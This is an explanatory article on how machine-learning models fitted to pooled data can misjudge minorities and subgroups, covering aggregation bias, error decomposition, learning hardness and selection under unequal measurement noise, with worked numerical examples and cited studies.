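# Differences Within Social Groups in Machine Learning: How Treating a Group as Uniform Can Harm Its Minorities

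## The argument and the terms it uses

Machine learning is a method of building software that makes predictions about new cases from patterns in old ones. For example, a bank gives a learning algorithm its past loan applications and a record of who repaid. The algorithm produces a model, which is a rule for predicting from a new application's details whether the applicant will repay. Hospitals, employers and websites also use models to make or support decisions about people. A pattern that holds for most of those people may be weaker, absent or reversed among the rest. This also happens within social groups, where the usual pattern for a category such as "Asian" or "women" describes some of its members badly.

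### Real names and fake names

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt illustrated the problem in *How big data is unfair* (2014) with a social network that wants software to sort real user names from fake ones. Most white Americans share their name with others, so a unique name suggests a fake profile. In some ethnic groups names vary far more, and a real person may well have a unique name. Software that has learned mostly from white American examples will tend to mark real people in those groups as fakes.

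The rarity of the name is called a feature, a piece of information about a person that the model uses. Whether the account is fake is the outcome, which the model predicts. Researchers write the features as X, the outcome as Y and the relationship between them as P(Y|X), the probability of the outcome given the features. This relationship can change direction between groups. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) points out that where most real names are unique, a popular name is more suspicious than a unique one.

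Birth records support the factual part of the example. In *The Causes and Consequences of Distinctively Black Names*, Fryer and Levitt (2003) studied more than sixteen million births in California between 1961 and 2000. Nearly 30% of Black girls received a name given to no other child born in the state that year, compared with 5% among Whites. The median Black child shared a name with 23 other children born that year, and the median White child with 351. These figures describe only real people, so a reversal also depends on how fakers choose names. If 20% of fake profiles carry a unique name, whatever group they imitate, then a unique name is four times as common among fakes as among real White users, but only about two thirds as common among fakes as among real Black women.

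Hardt's example alludes to the "Nymwars", a controversy over attempts by Google, Facebook and other companies to block users with uncommon names. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, described how Facebook locked Dana Lone Hill, a Lakota woman, out of her account for nearly a week, although she had sent documents straight away. Facebook relied on reports from other users to find suspect names, so the case shows people, rather than a learned model, applying a majority's idea of a normal name.

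### The argument in steps

Stated generally, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A learning algorithm selects the rule that makes the smallest average error on the training data.
2. The majority supplies most of the cases in that average, so errors on the majority weigh most.
3. In a minority, the features may have a different relationship to the outcome.
4. A model can therefore misjudge the minority often while its overall accuracy looks high.

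Hardt gives the example of a name classifier with a 5% error rate. Its errors might all be unavoidable. But if ethnic names are a tenth of the total, the classifier might instead be getting half of them wrong and all the other names right, which also gives 5%. Hardt compares a classifier that fails this way to a college that assesses most applicants carefully and tosses a coin for minority applicants.

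The argument concerns pooled models, which are fitted to everyone's data together and apply the same rule to all, such as a single credit formula for every applicant. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gave the name "aggregation bias" to the use of such a model for groups whose P(Y|X), the probability of an outcome given the inputs, differs. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines the term in much the same way. Suresh and Guttag's medical example is HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes. Its levels differ in complex ways across ethnicities and between the sexes, so a single model of diabetic complications may suit no group best, even when every group supplies equal amounts of data. When the amounts are unequal, the model fits the dominant group and the other groups bear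 the harm.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that the relationship differs between groups. Hardt wrote that if both groups "form one homogeneous population", extra data on the majority may help the minority too. For example, if blood pressure raises the risk of a stroke by the same amount in two groups, a hundred thousand records from the larger group improve the predictions for the smaller one. Similarly, in Fryer and Levitt's records, American-born Asians in California mostly received names much like those of White children, so a classifier trained on White names would probably work well for most of them. It might misclassify the names of about a tenth, who received names that are rare among Whites.

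The argument is also weaker when a model is flexible and has plenty of data, because it may learn both patterns. Hardt doubted that this would be easy, since learning a combination of two simple rules is generally much harder computationally than learning one. Barocas and colleagues add that a more complex model may mistake random noise for a true difference.

### The same argument inside a minority

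These steps apply to whatever population a developer starts with. A developer who fits a separate model to Asian Americans has created a new pool with its own large and small groups. Pew Research Center's *Key facts about Asian origin groups in the U.S.* reports that six origin groups made up 85% of Asian Americans in 2019 and largely shaped the figures for the whole category. Each of the other fifteen groups in the analysis made up about 2% or less. The median Asian household had an income of $85,800, and only Indian households, at $119,000, and Filipino households, at $90,400, had higher medians. Burmese households had a median of $44,400. No single origin group is a majority, since Chinese Americans, the largest, made up 22% in Pew's 2023 figures, but a few large groups together can still set a pattern that misdescribes the small ones.

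Naming is another example of differences within a group. Fryer and Levitt found that most Black parents in California moved towards distinctive names in the early 1970s, while about a quarter moved towards names more like those of Whites. A website that corrected its software by treating popular names as suspect among Black users would help many of them but misjudge those whose parents were in this quarter.

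A subgroup is a part of a larger group. It may be nested, meaning that it lies wholly inside a broader category, as Korean Americans do within Asian Americans. It may also be crossed, meaning that it is the overlap of two categories, such as Black women. For example, *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) broke down the errors of a voice recognition model, which identifies people by their voices, by sex and by eleven nationalities. The model performed worse than its overall average for women of every nationality except American. A single figure for women would have combined the results for American women, whose compatriots dominated the training data, with those for women of other nationalities.

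A latent subgroup is one that the data do not record. Scans labelled "tumour" may include a rare and dangerous type on which a model does badly, and breaking down performance by label will not reveal the failure. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) examined ways of finding such cases. Experts can relabel the images more finely, but this protects only the types they think to include. Algorithms can search for clusters of errors, but they work poorly when the model's encoding of the images does not separate the type in question. Checking performance by recorded details such as age and sex was still standard practice when *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) appeared, but recording sensitive attributes does not remove the problem. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Mixture Models for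 Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity*, note that a vulnerable subgroup may arise from an unknown interaction among several attributes, some of them continuous, like income.

Whether a subgroup is latent depends on the records as well as the people. Korean Americans are a nested subgroup in a census that records origin, but a latent one in a hospital file that has only the category "Asian".

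### Terms for people and for errors

Spread is how much the people in a group differ from one another. Statisticians measure it by the variance, the average squared distance from the group's mean, or by the standard deviation (SD), the square root of the variance. Test scores of 69, 70, 70 and 71 have the same mean as scores of 50, 60, 80 and 90, but the first set has an SD of about 0.7 and the second an SD of about 16.

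Signal noise is the random error with which a score or test measures a person's true quality or risk. A student who would average 70 over many sittings of an exam may get 64 one day and 77 another. Signal noise widens the range of scores that an examiner sees, as spread does, but it comes from the measurement rather than from real differences between people.

The remaining terms describe a model's errors and the fairness tests based on them. Suppose a lender's model predicts which applicants will default, and the lender refuses everyone the model flags. The table gives invented results for two groups of 100 applicants.

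| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 80 | 60 |
| Of these, refused | 8 | 6 |
| Applicants who would default | 20 | 40 |
| Of these, approved | 5 | 10 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 25% |
| Share of all applicants approved | 77% | 64% |

The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags, here the share of good borrowers whom the lender turns away. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses, here the share of defaulters who get a loan. "Positive" means only that the model predicts the outcome. In this case the outcome is default, so a positive prediction counts against the applicant.

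Equalised odds requires groups to have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, and the lender meets this definition of fairness. Demographic parity requires groups to receive favourable decisions at equal rates. The lender does not meet this definition, because it approves 77% of one group and 64% of the other. A model can therefore satisfy one definition of fairness but not another on the same data.

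Calibration concerns risk scores rather than yes-or-no decisions. A score is calibrated if the outcome occurs about as often as the score predicts, so about 20 of every 100 applicants given a 20% risk of default do default. A developer can check calibration for everyone at once or within each group. Some of the literature uses the more abstract terms "separation" and "sufficiency". Benger and Ligett explain in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness* that, for yes-or-no classifiers, separation corresponds to equalised odds and sufficiency to calibration within subgroups.

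### Averages, relationships and measurement

People who say that a group "is not uniform" may mean that its subgroups differ in their averages, in their feature-outcome relationships, or in their spread and the quality of their measurements. These claims need different evidence and have different consequences for a pooled model. A notation from Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, a review of statistical methods for varied populations, helps to keep them apart:

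θᵣ = θ₀ + δᵣ

Here r stands for a unit, which may be a subgroup, a hospital or a single person. θᵣ is the quantity of interest for that unit, θ₀ is the part that all units share, and δᵣ is the unit's departure from it. Homogeneity means that δᵣ is zero for every unit. Suppose that θ is the change in the risk of default for each extra $10,000 of income, and that the shared part is a fall of two percentage points. In a subgroup with a departure of +1.5 points, an extra $10,000 lowers the risk by only half a point. With a departure of +3 points, higher income goes with higher risk, so the pooled rule gets the direction of the relationship wrong.

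This departure can be zero even when subgroups have very different averages. Burmese American households have a much lower median income than Indian American households, but if households with the same income default equally often in both subgroups, one formula works for both. Bi and colleagues note that, in general, a common regression model requires groups to have the same relationship between features and outcome, but not the same distribution of features. Pew's income figures therefore do not show, by themselves, that pooling makes a lending model inaccurate for anyone.

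A difference in relationships means that people with identical recorded features have different chances of the outcome. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes the prevalence of such differences in tabular data (data in rows and columns, like a spreadsheet) to missing variables and hidden confounders, which are unrecorded causes that distort the visible pattern. If a lender records income but not savings, and one subgroup has smaller savings at each level of income, income will predict default differently in that subgroup. Recording savings could remove the difference, so it need not reflect anything deep about the group.

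Subgroups may share an average and an underlying relationship but differ in spread or in how noisy their signals are. More data will not always help them. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) divides a gap in error rates between groups into three parts, which come from a model that cannot fit the pattern, the instability of learning from limited data, and noise that would cause errors even in the best possible model with the same features. If the error from noise differs between groups, no model can close the gap without further information unless it predicts less accurately than the best possible model. Measurement error can also make relationships look different when they are the same. Random error in recorded income weakens its link with default, so a subgroup with poorer records can appear to have a departure that better records would remove.

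Suresh and Guttag show why the distinction matters with a hypothetical example. An engineer finds that a smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's, collects more pictures of women, and the results improve. A colleague whose model rates too few women as suitable for a job also collects more data on women, but the results don't improve. The model learned from human ratings that were biased against women, and the added ratings have the same bias.

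The notation also allows individual people to depart from their subgroup, so even a fine subgroup is an approximation. Bi and colleagues caution that dividing a population into groups does not prove that those types exist in nature. Fitting a separate model for every unit is not a general solution either, because estimates from a handful of records are unstable. Many methods therefore use shrinkage, which pulls an uncertain estimate towards an average, more strongly when the evidence is weaker. A subgroup with forty records would get an estimate close to θ₀, while one with forty thousand could keep most of its departure from θ₀.

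## How one model fitted to everyone learns the largest group's pattern

A pooled model uses the shared part θ₀ for everyone and sets every group's departure to zero. If the groups differ, the model may fit some of them poorly. How the learning algorithm adds up errors largely determines which groups it fits well.

### How average error weights the groups

Most learning algorithms look for the rule with the smallest average loss, a number that measures how bad each prediction is. A common choice is squared error, the square of the difference between the prediction and the outcome. An average over people is also an average over groups, weighted by their shares of the data:

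overall error = (share of A × average error in A) + (share of B × average error in B)

Suppose that group A makes up 90% of the data and group B the other 10%. A change to the rule lowers the average error in A by 0.1 and raises it in B by 0.5. The overall error falls by 0.04, because A's improvement subtracts 0.09 and B's loss adds 0.05. The algorithm therefore accepts the change, even though the average error rises five times as much in B as it falls in A. The calculation doesn't use group membership, but it counts each person equally, so the larger group has more influence on the result.

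In linear regression, which fits a straight line by minimising squared error, the weights have an exact formula. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of two groups, v₁ and v₂ the variances of the feature within them, and β₁ and β₂ the slopes of their separate lines. If the groups have the same average feature and the same average outcome, the slope of the pooled line is

β = (p₁v₁β₁ + p₂v₂β₂) / (p₁v₁ + p₂v₂)

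The slope of a least-squares line is the covariance of the feature and the outcome (a measure of how much they vary together) divided by the variance of the feature. Each group's covariance is therefore its slope times its variance. When the groups have equal means, the population's covariance and variance are the averages of the groups' values, weighted by each group's share of the population. Dividing the population's covariance by its variance gives the formula.

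For example, suppose the outcome equals the feature for the 90% of people in the majority (a slope of +1) and its negative for the 10% in the minority (a slope of −1). If the feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both groups, the pooled slope is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

| Mean squared error | Majority (90%) | Minority (10%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled line, slope 0.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.36 |
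| Feature ignored, same prediction for all | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The model explains 64% of the variation in the outcome, which many developers would consider a good result. But the minority's error is more than three times what it would be if the model did not use the feature, and the minority accounts for 90% of the total error despite being 10% of the population. Collecting ten times as much data in the same proportions would not fix this, because the slope would still be 0.8.

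The pooled rule can harm a minority even if the minority's slope is not reversed. If the feature had no relationship to the outcome in the minority, the pooled slope would be 0.9 and would add an error of 0.81, while ignoring the feature would add none. The pooled rule can also help a minority whose slope differs from the majority's. If the minority's slope were +0.5, the pooled slope would be 0.95 and the minority's error would be about 0.20, compared with 0.25 without the feature. With these shares and variances, the minority benefits from the pooled rule as long as its slope is above about 0.47.

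The formula weights each group by its share of the data multiplied by the feature's variance within that group. If the feature has a standard deviation of 3 in the minority, its variance there is 9, and the minority's weight of 0.1 × 9 equals the majority's 0.9 × 1. The two slopes then cancel, and the pooled slope is zero. A minority therefore has more influence than its share of the data when the feature varies more within it than within the majority, and less when the feature varies less.

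### When the groups' averages differ too

When the groups' averages differ, the slope's numerator gains p₁p₂ times the difference in the average feature times the difference in the average outcome, and its denominator gains p₁p₂ times the squared difference in the average feature. These terms can outweigh the relationships within the groups. In Simpson's paradox, a relationship that holds within every group reverses when an analyst combines the groups.

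Suppose three people in group A have feature values of 1, 2 and 3 and outcomes of 7, 8 and 9. Three people in group B have feature values of 5, 6 and 7 and outcomes of 3, 4 and 5. Within each group, the outcome rises by one for each unit of the feature. But the least-squares line through all six people falls by about 0.71 per unit, because the members of B have higher feature values and lower outcomes than the members of A.

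The pooled slope is still reversed if people like those in A make up 90% of the population, though it is milder, at −0.37. The majority's mean squared error is 1.31, compared with 0.83 for a model that ignores the feature and predicts the overall average, while the minority's is 6.4, compared with 13.6. A small group that lies far from the rest can therefore make the model less accurate for the large group, which is the opposite of what the simple version of the argument predicts.

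Adding a term for group membership, which lets the line sit higher for one group than for the other, fixes this case completely because both groups have a slope of +1. The same term changes nothing in the earlier 90/10 example, where the groups have equal averages. In that example, the slope has to vary by group.

### Aggregation bias and what flexibility can fix

The pooled slopes of 0.8 and zero are both examples of what Suresh and Guttag call aggregation bias, which is using one model for groups whose features relate differently to the outcome. The slope of 0.8 suits the dominant group, while the slope of zero suits neither group.

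Suresh and Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2021) gives an example from research on Twitter posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago. The researchers hired people from the community to interpret the posts. Some phrases that might signal aggression elsewhere were lyrics by a local rapper, and certain emojis and hashtags had local meanings. A model trained on all of Twitter would probably misread them. Suresh and Guttag distinguish this problem from representation bias, in which a model has too few examples of a group to learn from.

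A more flexible model can avoid aggregation bias only if its inputs give some indication of which rule applies to each person. In the 90/10 example, they give none. Someone with a feature value of 2 has a 90% chance of an outcome of 2 and a 10% chance of an outcome of −2, so the average outcome is 1.6, which is what the pooled line predicts. No neural network, however large, can achieve a lower average squared error from that feature alone.

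*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a difference between the best model for the population and the best model for each subgroup. These models are the same when group membership adds no information about the outcome beyond what the features provide.

The condition can fail even when the groups don't differ in behavior or biology. Pfohl and colleagues consider cases in which the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. Suppose that in each of two groups, 80% of people with a disease have a cough, compared with 10% of people without it. If 20% of the first group and 5% of the second have the disease, a cough implies a 67% chance of disease in the first group and a 30% chance in the second. P(Y|X) differs only because the disease is more common in the first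 group.

### Bias, variance and noise

Aggregation is one of several reasons why a model may make more errors in one group. Chen, Johansson and Sontag, whose *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) divides such a gap into three parts, express it as a formula:

gap = |(difference in noise) + (difference in bias) + (difference in variance)|

Each part has a different remedy.

| Main source of the gap | What it means | Suggested remedy |
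|---|---|---|
| Bias | The type of model cannot fit both groups well | A more flexible model |
| Variance | Predictions for one group depend heavily on which people were in the training data | More data, especially on that group |
| Noise | The recorded features predict the outcome less well in one group | Additional or better features |

Chen and colleagues measure bias by comparison with the best possible prediction from a person's features and group. A perfect prediction exists for anyone whose group is known, so the minority's error of 3.24 is entirely bias. They suggest using a more flexible model, but this would work only if the inputs included group membership or features that reveal it.

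Chen and colleagues tested the approach on census records of 32,561 people, predicting whether each earned more than $50,000. They used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and did not give it the person's sex. The model missed 44.8% of the women who earned more than $50,000, compared with 38.8% of the men, but it wrongly classified more of the lower-earning men as high earners (11.1%, compared with 3.3% of lower-earning women). Its overall error rate was about 8.5 percentage points higher for men.

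The difference in false negative rates fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. By extrapolating the curves, Chen and colleagues estimated that unlimited data would still leave gaps of about 4 points in false negatives and 8 points in false positives. One method estimated noise at 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women, which suggests that much of the remaining difference came from the features. The model missed 41.2% of high-earning women in executive and managerial jobs, compared with 15.7% of the men. In other occupations the figures were much closer, at 54.3% and 46.1%, so finer job categories for managers might have helped.

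A model is not always most accurate for the largest group. In an experiment on intensive-care patients, a model that predicted deaths from clinical notes was most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the sample, while White patients made up 70.8%.

Later work has extended the decomposition and found limits to its remedies. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, Wang, Gao and He (2023) separate the discrimination inherent in the data from the discrimination that developers' choices add. They found that existing fairness methods removed the second kind effectively on standard tabular datasets but left much room for improvement when data had missing values. *FairTree* (2026) applies the decomposition to audits that search for badly served subgroups. When it finds one, it attributes the difference to bias or variance if one is at least 1.5 times as large as the other, and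 otherwise to both.

The advice to collect more data on the affected group is less reliable than it appeared in 2018. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained models further on datasets of a fixed size, varying the share from a given subgroup between 0% and 100%. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not this further training included any of them. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had not been trained on that source. Three common explanations did not predict which subgroups would benefit: scarcity in the original training data, poor initial performance, and an imbalance between outcomes.

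Alloula and colleagues propose that the benefit depends on how far apart the subgroups lie in the model's internal representation. If the model represents younger and older patients' scans similarly, examples from either group will help with both. They proved a version of this for training that changes only a model's last layer, but their evidence that the separation causes the effect is preliminary. The result fits Hardt's condition that extra majority data may help a minority when the two form one homogeneous population. Even then, the two groups may not benefit equally. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows that the same estimation error in a shared model can reduce accuracy more for one group than another because their features have different distributions.

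### The difficulty of learning two rules at once

Even when the inputs contain enough information to tell the groups apart, an algorithm still has to find both rules. Hardt's *How big data is unfair* considers linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. Good algorithms exist for learning a single linear classifier, but Hardt wrote that no efficient algorithm was known for learning an arbitrary combination of two.

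In theoretical computer science, an algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, here the number of features n. A single linear rule can be learned efficiently from any distribution of data. The simplest combination of two rules is an intersection, in which a case must pass both. Until 2026, every known algorithm for learning intersections from arbitrary data took time exponential in n. *Learning Functions of Halfspaces* (Alman, Patel and Servedio, 2026) presents the first faster algorithm, which takes time roughly 2^√n, with further logarithmic factors in the exponent. This is a large theoretical improvement, but with 10,000 features, 2^√n is already about 10^30.

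Alman and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the "credit assignment problem". Suppose a lender approves only applicants who pass both an income rule and a debt rule. A refusal in the records does not show which rule the applicant failed, so it is unclear which rule the algorithm should learn from that case. Their method makes random guesses until it finds a region of the data where one rule almost always gives the same answer. If that answer is a pass, the other rule alone decides nearly every case there, and standard methods can learn it.

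As of November 2026, it was still unknown whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for arbitrary data, according to *Beyond Multi-Index Models* (2026). *Robust Learning of Multi-Index Models under Logconcave Distributions via Weak Partial Learners* (2026) reports that earlier work gives plausible evidence that the problem is hard.

These results have limited relevance to real groups because they concern algorithms that must succeed on every possible distribution of data, including contrived ones. *Beyond Multi-Index Models* notes that efficient algorithms exist for any fixed number of linear rules when the data follow a uniform or Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The difficulty also largely disappears when the records include each person's group, since an algorithm can then learn each rule from its own cases, if there are enough of them. Hardt's obstacle therefore matters most for latent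 subgroups, where the data don't indicate which rule produced which example.

### Whether large models remove the obstacle

A large neural network can represent many rules at once, but training may not find them. In *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*, Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025) studied data with hidden clusters that follow different rules. They proved that an ordinary network trained by gradient descent fails to detect the clusters, because part of the pattern has opposite signs in different clusters and cancels out in the pooled data, as slopes of +1 and −1 would in two groups of equal size.

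A mixture of experts succeeds on the same data. This design, used in some large language models, consists of several smaller networks and a router that decides which of them handle each input. Early in training, each small network learns a little of one cluster's rule, and the router then learns to send it cases from that cluster. The proof assumes that the clusters are equally common and that their inputs differ on average, which lets the router distinguish them. A rare subgroup whose inputs look like everyone else's meets neither condition, so the proof does not cover it.

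Experiments with trained models also suggest that size alone is not enough to mitigate bias. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models that match images with text. It measured worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the subgroup it handles worst. In one test, the models identified hair colour, and blond men were the rare case. In a harder test, the models classified cars in composite images where both the background and nearby objects could mislead, such as a country car in a city scene.

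Larger models were generally better at ordinary image recognition, with a correlation of 0.68 between size and accuracy. The correlation between size and worst-group accuracy was 0.48 for hair colour and only 0.05 for cars. In comparisons where only model size differed, the larger model gained an average of 2.6 points in ordinary accuracy but lost 4.2 points in worst-group accuracy on cars. This loss was not consistent, since worst-group accuracy rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13. The amount of training data had a stronger correlation with results on the car test, at 0.41. Data quality also mattered. Models trained on one carefully filtered dataset averaged 78.7%, while those trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size averaged 54.1%.

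This evidence is indirect. The car images contain no people, and the models failed on them by relying on misleading cues, whereas the argument here concerns relationships that really differ between groups. Sarridis and colleagues also tested only models with 3.6 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards.

Language gives more direct examples, because the same words can mean different things to different speakers. *RegioZH* (2026) used 2,607 questions to test whether language models choose the locally correct meaning of Chinese expressions from Mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia. It found substantial gaps between regions, and better prompting helped only a little. *DialectLLM* (2026) found that larger models handled English dialects better, although the gains levelled off at the largest sizes and the models were still biased towards dominant dialects.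 Claude Opus 4.1, since replaced by newer models, correctly identified 33% of the Canadian English dialogues and labelled 31% as American.

The benefits of scale also seem to depend on how much data a group supplies. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) found that the more often a world region's city names appeared in a sample of training text, the more closely the models' results for that region followed a predictable scaling curve, with a rank correlation of 0.8. A larger model has the capacity to learn a minority's rule, but it still needs examples of the rule and some sign of when to apply it.

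### The Facebook name case

Hardt's classifier of real and fake names was hypothetical. The closest real case is Facebook's suspension of Native American users under its real-name policy, but the evidence suggests that people, rather than software, flagged most of the suspended accounts.

A Facebook spokesperson told Bogado (2015), in *How White Separatists Disable Native American Facebook Accounts*, that the company relied on user reports, did not search for suspicious names itself, and had employees review identity documents by hand. EFF described the reporting process the same way. Bogado found that a user on a white separatist group's page had boasted of targeting Dana Lone Hill, the Lakota woman locked out for nearly a week. In a similar episode the year before, one person had reported several hundred accounts of drag performers and other LGBTQ users, according to Facebook's chief product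 officer, Chris Cox (2014). These were among several hundred thousand fake-name reports the company handled every week. Facebook later announced in its *Community Support FYI* (2015) that anyone reporting a name would have to give more information about the reason.

Software played some part. Dezbah Bahee told Bogado that Facebook's sign-up program rejected "Dezbah", the Navajo word for "warrior", as a nickname. Lance Browneyes said that the site refused "Browneyes" as a surname but accepted "Brown". Global Voices' *Stopped and Frisked by Facebook* (2015) says that a "robot" flagged another user, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Facebook Faces Class-Action from Native Americans Over Name Policy* presumes that the flags on Native names were automated. But none of these accounts describes a model that learned from data, and a sign-up form can reject names with a fixed list or a hand-written rule.

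The case therefore supports only the argument's claim about names, that a majority's idea of a normal name can exclude people whose real names don't fit it. More than a dozen Native users told Bogado that they had changed their names on the site, mostly to conventional English ones, and that Facebook had never disabled those accounts. If a company trained a classifier on users' reports of fake names, the model would learn from mistaken and malicious reports as if they were accurate.

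## How groups with equal averages can differ in spread, and what that does to selection

A selection rule can treat groups differently even when a feature means the same thing in each group and the groups are equally able on average. This happens when a university, employer or lender selects people above a high cutoff. The number who qualify depends on the top end of each group's distribution, which can differ greatly between groups with the same average.

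### True spread and signal noise

True spread and signal noise both widen the range of a group's scores. If the errors are random and unrelated to ability, the two sources of variation add up:

variance of scores = variance of true quality + variance of signal noise

We can't tell from a single sitting how much of the spread in scores comes from true quality and how much from noise. For example, two groups, B and C, could both have scores with a mean of 100 and an SD of 21.2. In B, true quality and noise each have an SD of 15. In C, true quality has an SD of 20.6 and noise has an SD of 5. The two sets of scores look identical, and 7.9% of each group score 130 or more. But only 2.3% of B have a true quality of 130 or more, compared with 7.3% of C.

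Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2021) note in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance* that male and female students have shown different variability on some tests. One cannot tell from the scores whether the difference comes from ability or from measurement, and Emelianov and colleagues think it is probably both.

Testing people twice can separate the two. If nobody's true quality changes between sittings, the correlation between the two sets of scores equals the share of the variance that comes from true quality. This correlation would be 0.5 in B and 0.94 in C.

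### The best estimate of one person

The economist Edmund Phelps proposed a model of hiring with noisy test scores in 1972. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, clarified what it implies. An employer wants to know a worker's skill but sees only a test score, which is the skill plus random noise. Skill and noise both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The employer's best estimate is a weighted mix of the group's average and the worker's own score:

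estimate = (1 − γ) × group average + γ × score

γ = variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of noise)

The weight γ is the test's reliability, which lies between 0 and 1. It is also the slope of the least-squares line that predicts skill from the score, because when the noise is unrelated to skill, the covariance of skill and score equals the variance of skill.

This is shrinkage applied to an individual. A score of 130 may come from someone of quality 120 who had a good day or someone of quality 140 who had a bad one. If the average is 100, there are more people at 120 than at 140, so good luck is the more likely explanation and the best estimate is below 130. When the test is noisier, the best estimate is closer to the average.

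Group A has the same mean of 100 and true SD of 15 as group B, but a noise SD of only 5. The weight on the score is 225/250 = 0.9 in A and 225/450 = 0.5 in B. A score of 130 gives an estimate of 127 for a member of A and 115 for a member of B. A score of 70 gives 73 in A and 85 in B, so low scorers get a higher estimate in the noisier group.

The evidence is mixed on which real groups have noisier scores. According to Aigner and Cain, Phelps mostly assumed that skill varied more among Black workers and that noise was equal, which would make the test more reliable for them. Aigner and Cain found this implausible and cited evidence that the SAT, an American admissions test, predicted college grades less reliably for Black students than for White students. By contrast, *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (Garg, Li and Monachou, 2020) cites a 2020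 University of California report that found test scores had more predictive power for under-represented groups.

### Selecting people above a cut-off

Suppose a university wants students with a quality of at least 130. It can apply this cut-off to the raw scores or to the shrunken estimates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True quality is 130 or more | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Raw score is 130 or more | 2.9% | 7.9% |
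| Shrunken estimate is 130 or more | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Raw score needed for an estimate of 130 | 133.3 | 160 |

Selecting on raw scores favours B because noise spreads B's scores more widely, with an SD of 21.2 compared with 15.8 in A. Shrinkage favours A instead, because it pulls B's estimates so far towards 100 that their SD is only 10.6, compared with 14.2 in A. A member of B then needs a raw score of 160 to be selected. Neither method selects the two groups at equal rates, although the same share of each is good enough.

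The imbalance grows as the cut-off rises. With shrunken estimates, members of A are about twice as likely as members of B to pass a cut-off of 115, over seven times as likely to pass 130 and about 70 times as likely to pass 145. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) describes a general version of this result by Cornell and Welch. In their model, members of the dominant group can send employers more signals of their ability, and the probability that they fill every job approaches one as the number of candidates per job increases.

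### Who gains and who loses within a group

With shrunken estimates, someone whose true quality is 130 has about a 25% chance of passing in A and a 2% chance in B. The member of A needs a score of 133.3, so the noise has to add 3.3 points, or two thirds of the noise's SD in A. The member of B needs it to add 30 points, or two SDs of the noise in B.

Noise also helps people of below-average quality. On average, an employer's estimate for a person of true quality q is (1 − γ) × 100 + γq. In B, people of quality 130 therefore receive an average estimate of 115, which is 15 points too low, and people of quality 70 receive an average estimate of 85, which is 15 points too high.

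Weaker members gain more from being in B when the cut-off is low. With a cut-off of 130, anyone with a true quality below 120 has a better chance of selection in B than in A, but the chance is less than 0.4% in either group. If an employer instead keeps everyone with an estimate of at least 85, a worker whose true quality is 80 has a 25% chance of being kept in A and a 75% chance in B.

Using raw scores does not fully protect B's best members either. With a raw cut-off of 130, someone of quality 145 almost always passes in A but has only an 84% chance in B. Someone of quality 110 has almost no chance in A and a 9% chance in B. The average true quality of those selected is 119.8 in B, compared with 132.5 in A. A group can therefore receive more than its share of places while its best candidates do worse than equally good candidates in another group.

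Garg and colleagues proved similar results for applications with several components, such as grades, letters and a test. In their model, a university can accept fewer than half of its applicants and knows how noisy each component is for each group. It admits too few members of the group with noisier components, and high-ability members of that group are less likely to be admitted than equally able members of the other group. This disadvantage eventually shrinks for the most exceptional students, whose estimated ability is above the admission threshold despite the noise.

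The students admitted from the noisier group are also less able on average. In the example, a cut-off of 130 on the shrunken estimates selects people whose true quality averages 135.1 in A and 133.1 in B. Someone who compared their later grades might conclude that B's members had needed a lower score to get in, although they needed 160 and A's members needed only 133.3.

The formula also uses the same noise level for everyone in a group. Suppose that half of B have a noise SD of 5, like the members of A, and the other half have a noise SD of 20.6. The average noise variance is still 225, so a university that knows only the group's overall figures gives every score in B a weight of 0.5. An accurately measured applicant who scores 135 should have an estimate of 131.5 and pass. The university instead estimates 117.5 and rejects the applicant because other members of the group have unreliable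 scores.

### Aigner and Cain's objection

Aigner and Cain argued that unequal noise need not be economic discrimination, which they defined as pay that does not match productivity. Suppose employers compete for workers and pay each one according to the shrunken estimate. Members of B with high scores earn less than members of A with the same scores, but members of B with low scores earn more. These differences cancel out, so average pay in both groups is 100, equal to average productivity. A law requiring equal pay for equal scores would therefore not raise the average pay of either group.

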